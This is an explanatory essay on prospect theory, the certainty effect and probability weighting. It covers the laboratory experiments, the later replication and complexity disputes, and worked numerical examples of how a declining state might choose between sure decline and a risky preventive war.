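# The certainty effect and probability weighting in the choice between certain decline and risky war

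## Preventive war and the weighting of probabilities

Political leaders who watch a rival overtake their country may see only two options. If they keep the peace, the rival will keep growing and their own state will decline. Going to war soon enough might prevent this decline, but it could also lead to a much worse disaster. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker against its rival later.

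Since the 1970s, psychologists have given people in laboratories a similar choice, usually over modest sums of money. They can accept a certain loss or take a gamble that may cancel the loss or enlarge it. People depart from the odds in two regular ways. They give a certain outcome more weight, relative to a probable one, than its probability warrants (the certainty effect), and they treat a very small chance either as larger than it is or as no chance at all. It is unclear whether governments share these habits, or which way the habits would push a state that fears decline, since the certainty effect favours war and the exaggeration of small chances favours peace.

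### The preventive motive

In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), the political scientist Jack Levy traces the motive for preventive war to leaders' perception that their state's military power and potential are falling relative to those of a rising adversary, and to their fear of what will follow. Even a state whose forces are growing can have this motive if its adversary's forces grow faster. Levy hypothesizes that the strength of the motive depends on how fast leaders expect their state to decline, how far behind they expect it to end up, how likely they think a later war is, and how likely they think a victory now would be with losses they could accept. His later essay *Preventive War* (2011) lists the feared consequences of decline: less bargaining leverage, growing demands from the stronger adversary, and the risk of having to fight anyway on worse terms.

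Pre-emption differs from preventive war, although the strategist Colin Gray complains that public debate misuses the word. A state pre-empts when it attacks because it believes it is about to be attacked. Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in 1967 was pre-emptive on Levy's account, and its bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive. A state that pre-empts would rather avoid war but wants the advantage of striking first, whereas a state that acts preventively wants the war, or at least wants it now, though it may try to provoke the other side into starting it. German leaders in 1914 wanted to block Russia's rise but still insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Only a leader considering preventive war faces anything like the laboratory choice, because a leader who fears decline over ten years has a peaceful option to compare with war, while one who expects an attack tomorrow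 does not.

A leader of a declining state usually has more than two options. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, most declining states respond by buying weapons, conscripting soldiers or finding allies. Levy's 1987 article includes alliances and industrial revival at home among the options, though he suspects that great powers hesitate to stake their long-term security on allies, because alliances change. The choice between decline and war is therefore a simplification, and a leader who sees only those two options has already ruled out the others. Bismarck, whom Levy quotes, likened preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". By 2011 Levy could think of no war for which the preventive motive had been a sufficient cause.

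### Expected value and expected utility

The simplest way to evaluate a risky choice is by its expected value, the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone must either hand over $45 or toss a coin, losing $100 on tails and nothing on heads. The toss has an expected loss of 0.5 × $100 = $50, so a person who goes by expected value hands over the $45.

Expected utility keeps the probabilities but replaces the dollars with a measure of how much each outcome matters to the person. This can reverse the answer. If the person has exactly $100 and needs all of it for the last train home, losing $45 is as bad as losing everything, so tossing the coin is sensible. A state that expects any decline to end in conquest has the same reason to gamble on war.

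So a gamble on war is not in itself evidence of bias. Theorists who assume states calculate correctly still expect some of them to fight when power is shifting, because a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. Levy notes that this "commitment problem" is one of only two or three routes to war that such theorists recognise. A psychological argument therefore needs evidence that leaders were more willing to gamble than their own aims and estimates of the odds would justify.

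### The parts of prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose, not how they should. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the theory and estimated its parameters.

People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, rather than total wealth. The reference point is often the status quo, but it need not be. A government that has just lost a province may measure from the old border, so it sees the present border as a loss and recovering the province as only undoing that loss. The choice of reference point therefore matters a great deal, but the theory does not settle it, and Tversky and Kahneman themselves say that no formal theory of framing exists. *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining*, one of the few attempts to build prospect theory into a formal model of bargaining between states,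 has to work through four types of reference point. Any interpretation of Japan's decision in 1941, and any forecast about a state that falls behind in AI, must first establish what the leaders counted as a loss.

The value function describes how much a gain or loss of a given size matters. It flattens as the amounts grow, so going from losing nothing to losing $100 hurts more than going from losing $900 to losing $1,000. Tversky and Kahneman raise the amount to a power, with a median estimate of 0.88, which makes a loss of $200 about 1.84 times as bad as a loss of $100 rather than twice as bad. For a state that already expects a heavy loss from peace, the flattening makes the further loss from a failed war look smaller. A numerical comparison of decline and war therefore needs this curve as well as the probabilities.

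Loss aversion is the finding that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, by a factor of 2.25 on the same estimates. It makes declining states reluctant to give ground, but it doesn't favor war when every outcome is a loss, because the factor then multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Where war might bring a gain over the reference point, loss aversion weighs against fighting. People offered an even chance of winning or losing money, for example, typically want the prize to be at least double the stake. The reference point therefore also matters because leaders can view a war to keep something quite differently from a war to acquire it, even when the battlefield odds are the same.

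The last element is the decision weight, which is the influence an outcome's probability has on the choice. In expected utility theory, an outcome that is twice as likely gets twice the weight. In prospect theory, a weighting function, w(p), turns the probability p into a weight that may be larger or smaller than p. The certainty effect and the treatment of small chances are both part of this element, so it bears most directly on American restraint towards the Soviet and Chinese bombs and on the nuclear scares of 1962 and 2022.

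### From probabilities to weights

For losses, Tversky and Kahneman fitted this function to the choices of 25 graduate students:

w(p) = p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d)^(1/d), with d = 0.69

If d were 1, the weight would equal the probability. At 0.69 the formula yields these values:

| Probability of the loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4% |
| 5% | about 11% |
| 50% | about 45% |
| 90% | about 77% |
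| 99% | about 95% |
| 100% | 100% |

Decision weights are higher than probabilities at the low end, equal to them somewhere between 35% and 40%, and lower from there until certainty, where they are equal again. The weighting curve is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. Going from no chance to a 1% chance adds about four points of weight, and going from 99% to certainty adds more than five. In the middle, one extra point of probability adds only about 0.6 of a point.

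Tversky and Kahneman explain the shape by the same principle that flattens the value function. People notice a change less the further it lies from a natural boundary. The boundary for money is the reference point, and the boundaries for probability are impossibility and certainty. People therefore react strongly when an impossible outcome becomes possible or a possible one becomes certain, and less strongly when a probability moves from 40% to 50%. Kahneman later named the jump in weight just above zero the possibility effect. Jason Collins, in a teaching text on behavioural economics, notes that the jumps at the two ends are effectively one phenomenon, because a 99% chance of an outcome is also a 1% chance of missing it.

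Tversky and Kahneman report that the formula fits the data reasonably well between 5% and 95%, so the table's figures for 1% and 99% extend the curve beyond that range. They write that very small probabilities may be "greatly overweighted or neglected altogether", and the formula does not predict which. The formula also assumes that people have been told the odds. Levy observes that governments seldom know the probabilities they face, and Tversky and Kahneman report signs that people weigh vague chances differently from stated ones. The figures are best read as a guide to the direction and rough size of the distortion in people who have been told the odds.

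A war can also end in more than two ways. The 1992 version of prospect theory handles this by weighting cumulative probabilities, starting from the worst outcome. Suppose a war carries a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 45% chance of ordinary defeat. Catastrophe gets a weight of about 11%. Catastrophe and ordinary defeat together have a probability of 50% and a weight of about 45%, so ordinary defeat gets the remaining 34%, well below its actual probability of 45%.

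### Two opposite pulls

People are more averse to a sure loss, relative to a likely larger one, than they would be if they weighted losses by their probabilities. For example, a person might face a choice between losing $45 for certain and tossing a coin with a 50% chance of losing $100. The toss has an expected loss of $50, but people weight the 50% chance as only about 45%, which reduces the loss to roughly $45, the same as the sure loss. The value function then favors the toss, because losing $100 feels only about twice as bad as losing $45, although it is 2.2 times as much money. The effect can be strong. On Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a sure loss of $100 is as unwelcome as a 64% chance of losing $200, which has an expected loss of $128. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* describes an article in which Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon applied the same aversion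 to conflict, using the example of a certain loss of $890 and a 90% chance of losing $1,000.

Levy had already applied the finding to declining states in 1987. Leaders who regard decline as certain should be more willing to gamble on war than expected utility theory predicts. He also noted that a rising state should avoid war, because it expects a nearly certain gain that war would put at risk. This contradicts the older view of the power transition theorist A.F.K. Organski, who expected the rising challenger to start the war.

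The argument is weakest in assuming that decline is certain. Levy notes that statesmen who call a future war inevitable presumably mean that it is very probable, and in *Preventive War* he describes inaction as a gamble too. The rival may falter or prove willing to settle. If leaders recognize this, they are choosing between two gambles, and the costs of peace no longer get the extra weight that certainty would have given them.

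Leaders who overweight a small chance of catastrophe are more inclined towards peace. On the 1992 estimates, a 5% chance of losing $1,000 is about as unwelcome as a sure loss of $83, although the expected loss is only $50. People buy insurance for much this reason, and a leader with the same weights would give up more than the odds justify to avoid a 5% risk of national ruin. However, Tversky and Kahneman predict this caution only where the outcomes are not extreme, and a ruinous war is an extreme outcome. The restraint also disappears if leaders ignore the small chance instead of overweighting it, because they then compare a sure decline with a war whose worst outcome they have left out.

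### Misjudging a chance and misweighing it

The discussion so far concerns people who know the correct probability but don't weigh it proportionately. Leaders can also get the probability wrong. A general who believes his army has a 70% chance of winning, when the true figure is 30%, may recommend war because of that false belief, even if he weighs every probability in exact proportion. The chapter *Hawkish Biases* separates these two kinds of error in its list of biases that affect conflict. It lists overconfidence, which makes violence more likely, separately from the tendency to take risks to avoid losses.

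The two errors can produce the same decision. Suppose the true chance that a crisis ends in nuclear war is 1%. One leader thinks it is 4% and weighs it at 4%. Another knows it is 1% but still weighs it at 4%. They will be equally cautious, but better intelligence would change only the first leader's conduct.

The errors can also compound each other, and the effect is large near certainty. Under the formula for losses, a leader who correctly judges a decline to be 90% likely gives it a weight of about 77%, while a leader who takes the same decline for certain gives it 100%. Because the curve is steep near certainty, a ten-point mistake about the odds adds about twenty-three points of weight, which favors war. To tell how much of a real decision came from belief and how much from weighting, a historian needs some record of what the leaders thought the odds were, and governments have rarely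 written that down as a number.

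## Experiments on sure losses and small chances

Experimenters avoid the problem of missing records by stating the odds themselves. For *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave students and university teachers booklets of up to a dozen choices, with every probability and sum of money written out. No real money was at stake, so respondents had to imagine that each choice was real and mark what they would do, knowing that there was no "correct" answer. Most of the imaginary losses equaled or exceeded the median family's monthly take-home income of about 3,000 Israeli pounds.

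### Certain losses and likely losses

Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between losing 3,000 pounds for certain and taking an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble has the larger expected loss, at 3,200, yet 92% preferred it. When they divided both probabilities by four, which made the options a 25% chance of losing 3,000 and a 20% chance of losing 4,000, only 42% chose the larger, less likely loss. The table gives these results, the results for two other pairs of losses (presented to 66 people), and the results when the same sums were gains.

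| Smaller, likelier amount | Larger, less likely amount | Chose the larger amount when it was a gain | Chose the larger amount when it was a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% | 92% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% | 42% |
| 90% chance of 3,000 | 45% chance of 6,000 | 14% | 92% |
| 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 73% | 30% |

The flattening of the value function could fully explain why 92% refused the sure loss, so their choice alone is not evidence of a certainty effect. Someone who weights probabilities in proportion will prefer an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000 if losing 4,000 is less than 1.25 times as bad as losing 3,000, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. On the value curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, it is about 1.29 times as bad, but a curve that flattens somewhat faster would bring the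 ratio below 1.25.

A consistent person should give the same answer when both probabilities are divided by four. The choice is then between a 20% chance of losing 4,000 and a 25% chance of losing 3,000. Since 0.20 / 0.25 is again 0.8, the person should still risk the larger loss only if it is less than 1.25 times as bad as the smaller one. So whatever the shape of the value curve, a consistent person would not gamble to escape the sure loss and then prefer the smaller loss when neither is likely. If the same 95 people answered both problems, at least half of them switched.

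Decision weights can account for the switch. Under the 1992 formula, lowering the probability of a loss from 100% to 80% cuts its weight by a third, from 100% to about 67%. The same proportional cut in probability, from 25% to 20%, reduces the weight by only an eighth, from 29.4% to 25.7%. Making a certain loss less than certain therefore brings more relief than an equal proportional cut in a modest risk.

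Kahneman and Tversky concluded that certainty makes a gain more attractive and a loss more unwelcome. They had considered the simpler idea that people just like certainty, but it fails for losses, because nearly everyone rejected the sure loss of 3,000 in favor of a gamble with a larger expected loss.

They also cite an older experiment by Williams, whose subjects were indifferent between doing nothing and a gamble with a 65% chance of winning 100 and a 35% chance of losing 100. When the alternative to gambling was a sure loss of 100, they were indifferent at an 80% chance of losing 200 and a 20% chance of losing nothing. In both cases the gambler would end up either 100 better off or 100 worse off than someone who refused, but the subjects tolerated a far higher chance of the bad result when refusing meant a loss. If leaders behave in the same way, a government that sees its coming decline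 as a loss will take much worse odds in war than one that has already accepted the decline.

### Very small chances and partial protection

The last two rows of the table each compare options with equal expected losses. When the losses were likely, 92% preferred a 45% chance of losing 6,000 to a 90% chance of losing 3,000. When the losses were very unlikely, 70% preferred a two-in-a-thousand chance of losing 3,000 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 6,000. When the chances were this small, people seem to have largely ignored the difference in probability and chosen by the size of the loss.

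A leader comparing two courses of action that each carry a tiny risk of disaster might likewise choose the one with the milder disaster. But this experiment doesn't show how much people would give up to eliminate a one-in-a-thousand risk, and it can't show whether they would have noticed the risk if Kahneman and Tversky had not stated it.

Kahneman and Tversky also asked 95 Stanford students about insurance that removes only half of a risk. The students imagined a policy against fire or theft, priced so that they were undecided about buying it. The insurer then offered a cheaper version, which Kahneman and Tversky called probabilistic insurance. The owner pays half the premium. If a loss occurs on an odd day of the month, the owner pays the other half and the insurer covers the loss in full. On an even day, the insurer refunds the payment and the owner bears the loss. Eighty percent of the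 students refused the cheaper version.

The usual economic account of why people buy insurance implies that a person who is undecided about a full policy should want one that gives half the protection for half the premium. The account assumes that each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before, so the first half of the premium hurts less than the second. The refusals suggest that people value a cut in risk from, say, 2% to 1% less than a cut from 1% to nothing.

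A war that would only set a rival back by a few years is a kind of half policy, as is an alliance or an arms programme that makes a later attack less likely. If leaders think as these students did, they will undervalue such measures and be drawn to whatever they believe would end the danger completely. That could equally be a war or a settlement, so the finding alone does not imply that leaders will prefer to fight.

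How someone describes a partial measure also matters. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, mention an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that lowers the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine better when it was described as fully protecting against one of two equally common strains than when it was described as working half the time, though the benefit is identical. A general may likewise win more support by promising to destroy one threat entirely than by promising to halve the total danger, even if the two promises amount to the same thing.

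### Outcomes that are certain only on a condition

Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 article partly answers Levy's point that keeping the peace is itself a gamble. They found that people will treat an outcome as certain when it is certain only at one stage of a problem, a pattern they named the pseudocertainty effect.

Three groups answered questions about small cash prizes, knowing that one person in ten would actually play. In the first group, 78% chose a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $45. The second group considered a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize. Those who reached the second stage would receive either $30 for sure or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose before the game began. Here 74% chose the $30. With the first stage included, the choice was between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. When the third group saw the options described that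 way, only 42% chose the $30.

The effect also appeared with losses, and with lives instead of money. Most people found "a sure loss of 75 lives" in an epidemic worse than an 80% chance of losing 100. But they preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. In another version, Tversky and Kahneman told people that lives were at risk only if a particular virus had caused the disease, and that the probability of this was 10%. If it had, one programme would lose 75 lives for sure and the other had an 80% chance of losing 100. This was again a choice between a 10% chance of 75 deaths and an 8% chance of 100, but people answered as if the 75 deaths were certain.

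A minister who says "if our rival keeps growing, we are bound to fall behind" is describing an outcome that is certain only on a condition. The experiments do not quite show that he will give this decline the full weight of a sure loss. In the epidemic problem, people could safely ignore the harmless virus because both programmes then led to the same result. A state considering preventive war cannot safely ignore the chance that its rival will falter anyway, because in that case it would lose nothing by keeping the peace but would still suffer the losses of a war if it fought. Tversky and Kahneman did not test whether people would ignore a chance that was relevant to their decision. Their result applies more directly to a government that has already assumed a future attack and is choosing between ways to meet it.

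### How much people would pay to avoid a gamble

The 1979 booklets recorded which option people preferred but not how strongly. Tversky and Kahneman measured this in their 1992 study with 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford who had no special training in decision theory. Each student attended three one-hour sessions and received $25. A computer displayed a gamble and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second list, with more closely spaced amounts, narrowed down the sum at which the student switched. Tversky and Kahneman took that sum as the gamble's cash value.

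The median student would have accepted a sure loss of $84 to avoid a 95% chance of losing $100, and $42 to avoid a 50% chance. These sums are less than the expected losses of $95 and $50, so the students preferred gambling to a sure loss equal to the expected one. To avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, they would have accepted a sure loss of $8, which is more than the expected $5. With gains, the students did the reverse, avoiding risk when a gain was likely and seeking it when a gain was unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman call this combination the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts of it.

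The students varied a good deal. With small chances of loss, they took the cautious option in 80% of their choices overall, but two of the 25 preferred the gamble 80% of the time. Individual answers were also unstable. When students valued the same gamble again in another session, the correlation between the two sets of values averaged only 0.55. Decisions for war usually depend on a handful of people, and a historian cannot infer how one particular prime minister weighed the odds from a pattern that describes most of a group.

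The results are least reliable for very small chances. For a 1% chance of losing $200, the median sure loss was $3, one and a half times the expected loss, but for a 1% chance of losing $400 it was $14, three and a half times the expected loss. These uneven answers fit Tversky and Kahneman's warning about very small probabilities. The experiment tested no probability below 1%, and nuclear risks in a crisis may well be lower than that.

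The same article reports a test closer to the conditions governments face, because the subjects were not told the odds. They were 156 money managers at a workshop, and the payoffs depended on how far the Dow Jones share index would move by the next day. In one problem, 68% chose a guaranteed $25,000 over an option that would pay $75,000 after a large rise, nothing after a moderate one and $25,000 otherwise. Tversky and Kahneman then removed the $25,000 that both options paid in the "otherwise" case. Removing the same amount from both options should not change a consistent chooser's preference, but 77% now preferred the chance of $75,000, and 53% of the managers gave the inconsistent pair of answers. Their experience with risk evidently did not prevent the inconsistency, although the problem involved only gains and the payoffs, like those in the booklets, were probably imaginary.

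### Replication and noise

*The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (IPS News, 2020) reports that a team repeated the 1979 problems with more than 4,000 people in 19 countries, who answered nearly every question as the first respondents had. There is more doubt about how to interpret these answers than about whether they can be replicated.

The common-ratio effect is economists' name for the switch people make when both probabilities shrink by the same factor. It is related to the Allais paradox, which the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. The money managers' problem is a variation on that paradox. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reexamined 39 articles with 143 experimental designs and 14,909 observations. They found that the effect depends systematically on the design of the problem. For example,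 it appears more often when the probabilities shrink by a lot and when the middle prize is close to the top one. Kahneman and Tversky's problem had both features, since it cut the probabilities to a quarter and its smaller sum was three-quarters of the larger.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, raise the more basic problem that people make mistakes. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the gamble in both problems but sometimes chooses the other option by mistake. Cutting the probabilities to a quarter also shrinks the difference between the options, so mistakes become more common and the share who gamble moves towards half. An experimenter would see a common-ratio effect even though nobody's preferences had changed. The researchers therefore asked 900 people online to put a value on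 the options, which they argue gives a valid test under common assumptions about error. They found no evidence of the systematic preference that the certainty effect implies.

The results for losses in the 1979 table are open to this criticism. The share who gambled fell from 92% to 42%, but 42% of 95 people is not reliably different from half, and Kahneman and Tversky did not mark the opposite majority of 58% as statistically significant. Random error alone might therefore account for much of the drop. The results for gains are harder to explain this way, because the share rose from 20% to a clear majority of 65%. Random error can move a group that leans one way towards an even split, but in the simple case where everyone leans the same way, it cannot produce a majority on the other side. The same reasoning supports the finding on tiny chances of loss, where the share choosing the larger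 loss fell from 92% to 30%.

The evidence that an argument about preventive war needs most is therefore also the easiest to dispute. Random marking cannot explain why 92% of people refused a sure loss, so there is little doubt that people gamble to avoid one. It is unclear whether they do so because the loss is certain or because large losses feel nearly as bad as very large ones. If the second explanation is right, a leader who recognises that decline is only probable may be almost as willing to fight as one who thinks it certain.

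Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) respond in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that tests based on valuations, like those McGranaghan and colleagues used, can also be biased. McGranaghan and her colleagues do not claim that expected utility theory describes people correctly. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2024), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tried a wide range of sums and probabilities and found that people's departures from the theory varied systematically with these and differed greatly from one person to the next.

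### The dispute over complexity

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024), the economist Ryan Oprea asked whether these patterns depend on risk. People in his experiment put a value on sets of 100 boxes containing money. For example, 90 boxes might each contain a loss of $25 and the other ten nothing. Under one rule, a computer opened one box at random, so the set was an ordinary gamble with a 90% chance of losing $25. Under the other, the person received the average of all 100 boxes, a certain loss of $22.50. Oprea calls this riskless version a mirror. Its value is a matter of arithmetic, so valuing it at anything other than a loss of $22.50 is a mistake.

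In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online misvalued the mirrors, which carried no risk, in much the same way as the gambles. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles. People who departed furthest from expected value in the gambles also tended to do so in the mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed the pattern in the gambles but not in the mirrors. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like probability weighting consists of errors people make when something is hard to value, whether or not it is risky.

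The psychologist Uri Simonsohn raised an objection on the blog Data Colada that he had developed with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. Before the valuations, 75% of participants got at least one question about the rules wrong. Among the other 25%, the median person valued the mirrors correctly and the gambles as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of participants also gave answers that make no sense on any theory, putting a higher value on a clearly worse option, such as a 10% chance of $25 over a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

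According to Simonsohn, confused people can produce the fourfold pattern by accident. If people pick numbers at random when asked to value a 90% chance of losing $25, their answers will average about $12.50. This is well below the correct $22.50, so the experimenter will think they underweight likely losses. If the chance of loss is 10%, the same random answers will be far above the correct $2.50 and will look like exaggerated fear of a small risk. Simonsohn notes that a simple choice between two options avoids this problem, because random answers split 50:50. The 1979 booklets used such choices. The 1992 study relied on lists of sure amounts, though its computer rejected some inconsistent answers and made students try again.

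In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea answered that his critics' result depends on using the median. Among people who made no errors on the questions, the average value of the mirrors on every task still differed from the correct one in the direction prospect theory predicts. Mistakes in mirrors also remained correlated with behaviour in gambles. He added that the questions were meant to teach the rules and that people learned quickly from their errors, so a wrong answer is poor evidence of lasting confusion.

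Both sides' figures can be correct. Most careful participants got the mirrors right, and those who did not tended to err in one direction. Careless answers also lean in that direction, so the average does not show whether the remaining errors come from a habit of thought or from inattention. However, the median valuations of the gambles among people who understood the rules still followed the pattern prospect theory describes, which would be surprising if confusion were the whole explanation.

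Later work has mostly gone against the stronger reading of Oprea's results. Data Colada describes an experiment by Wu in which people made simple choices instead of stating values. They were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones when there was risk, but not with mirrors. Oprea, however, cites a follow-up by Vieider in which simple choices over mirrors and gambles were nearly identical. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of subjects valued 90 boxes of $25 less than 10 such boxes, and that those who avoided this mistake valued mirrors much closer to their true worth.

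The decision theorist Peter Wakker accepts Oprea's basic finding but disputes his conclusions. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), Wakker points out that Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the pattern was rational or confined to risk. They traced it to general features of perception, such as the way people judge brightness or temperature against what they are used to. In his view, finding the same pattern in riskless problems therefore supports their theory, and complexity helps explain the pattern without replacing the theory. Wakker and Oprea disagree less than the dispute suggests, since Oprea denies in his *Reply to Data Colada* that he rejects prospect theory as a description of what people do.

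For the question of war, the dispute matters more for what would stop people from gambling on losses than for whether they do. Better analysis can correct a mistake, but it will not change a settled attitude to risk. Oprea found that the pattern was substantially weaker, with and without risk, among undergraduates playing for five times the usual stakes. Making the arithmetic easier had little effect, which he takes to mean that people avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly. If complexity is the cause, a cabinet might make smaller errors than people in the laboratory, because it has far more at stake and has officials to do that work. But its errors could also be larger, because a war is much harder to value than 100 boxes of money.

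### Odds learned from experience

In most of these experiments, people read the probabilities on a page or a screen. In another line of research, participants learn the odds by trying out two options many times, perhaps by pressing buttons that each produce a payoff, and then decide which one to play for money. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who learn the odds this way give rare outcomes too little weight, whereas people who are told the odds tend to give them too much.

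Chance in small samples explains part of the difference. If an option has a 5% chance of a heavy loss, someone who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing that loss (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Such a person's choice reflects a sample without the loss more than a misweighing of its probability. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference remains once people have seen rare events as often as they really occur, and they have not settled on a common theory for the two situations. Wakker cites a 2023 article by Spiliopoulos and Hertwig whose title asks whether one model can describe both.

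Leaders learn about risks from both stated odds and experience. An adviser may tell a president that an attack carries a 5% risk of nuclear war, which resembles the experiments with stated odds and might lead him to exaggerate the danger. The same president may also have lived through several crises that ended peacefully. No leader has experienced a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, so one who judges by experience may come to treat the chance as zero. There is therefore some reason to expect leaders to neglect small risks as well as overweight them, but the experiments do not show which source a leader would rely on.

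### Lives and military options

Few of the experiments so far resemble a decision about war, although some concern deaths rather than money. In the most famous, from the 1981 article, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the first. Another group read the same options described as deaths, so the first programme meant that 400 people would die, and 78% chose the second.

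Critics have noticed that "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so the two groups may have understood the programmes differently. DeKay and Dou concluded in 2024 that such mismatched descriptions partly cause the difference. But the difference remains when experimenters correct the descriptions, according to the title of a follow-up study, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026).

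The political scientists Berejikian and Zwald applied the same idea to military crises. Their scenarios concerned extended deterrence, in which a state threatens to fight to protect an ally. Participants chose between maintaining deterrence and escalating, and the researchers varied only how they described the possible results of the military options. The wording changed how much risk participants would accept and how willing they were to escalate. Berejikian and Zwald take this as evidence against the common assumption that the public's tolerance for risk stays the same throughout a crisis.

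The researchers recruited members of the public through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Their answers, like those in surveys on the use of nuclear weapons, may be some evidence of the pressure voters put on a government, but they are weak evidence about presidents and generals, who have more information and must face the consequences of their decisions. The experiment tested the effect of wording, but it did not compare a certain decline with a probable one or measure how people weigh a small chance of catastrophe.

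Berejikian and Zwald note that experimenters, unlike historians, can set the reference point through the wording of a problem. In real crises, they add, drawing on Kahneman and Tversky, people may measure their losses from events they have only imagined.

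## A declining state's choice in numbers

*Why Hawks Win*, a 2007 Foreign Policy article by Kahneman and Renshon, uses the choice between a certain loss of $890 and a 90% chance of losing $1,000 to explain why the losing side in a war keeps fighting. Most people prefer the gamble, even though its expected loss is larger, at $900. American policymakers in Vietnam, and later in Iraq, could withdraw and accept a sure loss, or stay with a small chance of avoiding it. Renshon told Harvard Magazine that people framed the Iraq debate this way, with withdrawal as certain defeat and more troops as a chance at some sort of victory.

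A declining state that is still at peace is in a different position. In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon write that the only thing worse than a sure loss is one that is also immediate. Decline can take decades, and a leader may be able to leave it to a successor. They also note that leaders on the brink of defeat often have little more to lose personally by fighting on, which is not true of a leader secure in office who is considering starting a war. Applying the gamble to preventive war therefore goes beyond their own use of it. Even there, they call it unreasonable to expect a theory about monetary gambles to predict or explain how national leaders wage war.

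The $890 choice also shares a weakness with Kahneman and Tversky's sure loss of 3,000 pounds, since the flattening of the value function could explain it alone. On the 1992 estimates, losing $890 feels about 90.3% as bad as losing $1,000, so someone who gave the 90% chance a weight of exactly 90% would already slightly prefer the gamble. *Hawkish Biases* uses a sure loss of $900 instead and cites both the flattening and the certainty effect, calling the certainty effect "probably more important". The estimates support this, since a sure loss of $900 feels 91.1% as bad as losing $1,000, while a 90% chance of losing $1,000 has a weight of only 77.5%. The flattening accounts for about one percentage point of that gap and the decision weight for more than twelve.

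### A sure decline and a risky war

An invented example can separate the two causes. Suppose a state's leaders measure losses from its present position. If they keep the peace, they will certainly lose 80 through decline. If they go to war, they have an 85% chance of losing 100 and a 15% chance of losing nothing. The expected loss from war is 85, so leaders who minimize expected loss would choose decline.

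The curved value function narrows the difference without reversing it. With the exponent of 0.88, the costs become:

- Decline: 80^0.88 = 47.3
- War: 0.85 × 100^0.88 = 0.85 × 57.5 = 48.9

Leaders who feel losses in this way but weigh the odds in proportion still keep the peace. Decision weights change the answer. The formula for losses turns an 85% chance into a weight of about 72%, while the certain decline keeps its full weight:

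- Decline: 1 × 47.3 = 47.3
- War: 0.717 × 57.5 = 41.3

The leaders now prefer war, although they have not misjudged anything and know that they will probably lose. With these numbers, they would fight to avoid any sure decline larger than about 69. To avoid a sure decline of 80, they would accept up to a 93% chance of defeat.

### Where loss aversion matters

Loss aversion does not affect this choice, because every outcome is a loss. Multiplying the loss calculated for each option by Tversky and Kahneman's factor of 2.25 gives 106.4 for decline and 92.9 for war, so the leaders still fight. They would also fight if the factor were 1.955, the mean that Brown, Imai and colleagues found in a review of 607 published estimates.

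Loss aversion no longer cancels if the leaders have already accepted the decline and measure gains and losses from the position it will leave them in. Peace is then neither a gain nor a loss. War offers a 15% chance of gaining 80, because victory would restore what they had accepted losing, and an 85% chance of losing a further 20. The actual outcomes and their odds are the same as before. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a slightly different weighting curve for gains, with a parameter of 0.61 instead of 0.69, which makes the chance of victory worth 10.7. The further loss counts for 10.0 before loss aversion and 22.5 after it, so the leaders keep the peace. With the lower loss-aversion factor that Brown and colleagues found, the loss would count for 19.6, and the leaders would still keep the peace.

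Without loss aversion, these leaders would have chosen war by a narrow margin (10.7 against 10.0). Loss aversion therefore restrains a state only if it has accepted its decline.

### A one percent chance of ruin

Now suppose that war also brings a 1% chance of nuclear ruin, a loss of 1,000, and that the chance of ordinary defeat falls from 85% to 84%. The chance of no loss stays at 15%, and the expected loss from war rises from 85 to 94.

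A loss of 1,000 becomes 436.5 on the value curve, and the formula gives the 1% chance a weight of about 4%. Ruin and ordinary defeat together still have a probability of 85% and a weight of 71.7%, so ordinary defeat gets what remains after ruin has taken its share:

0.0397 × 436.5 + 0.6776 × 57.5 = 56.3

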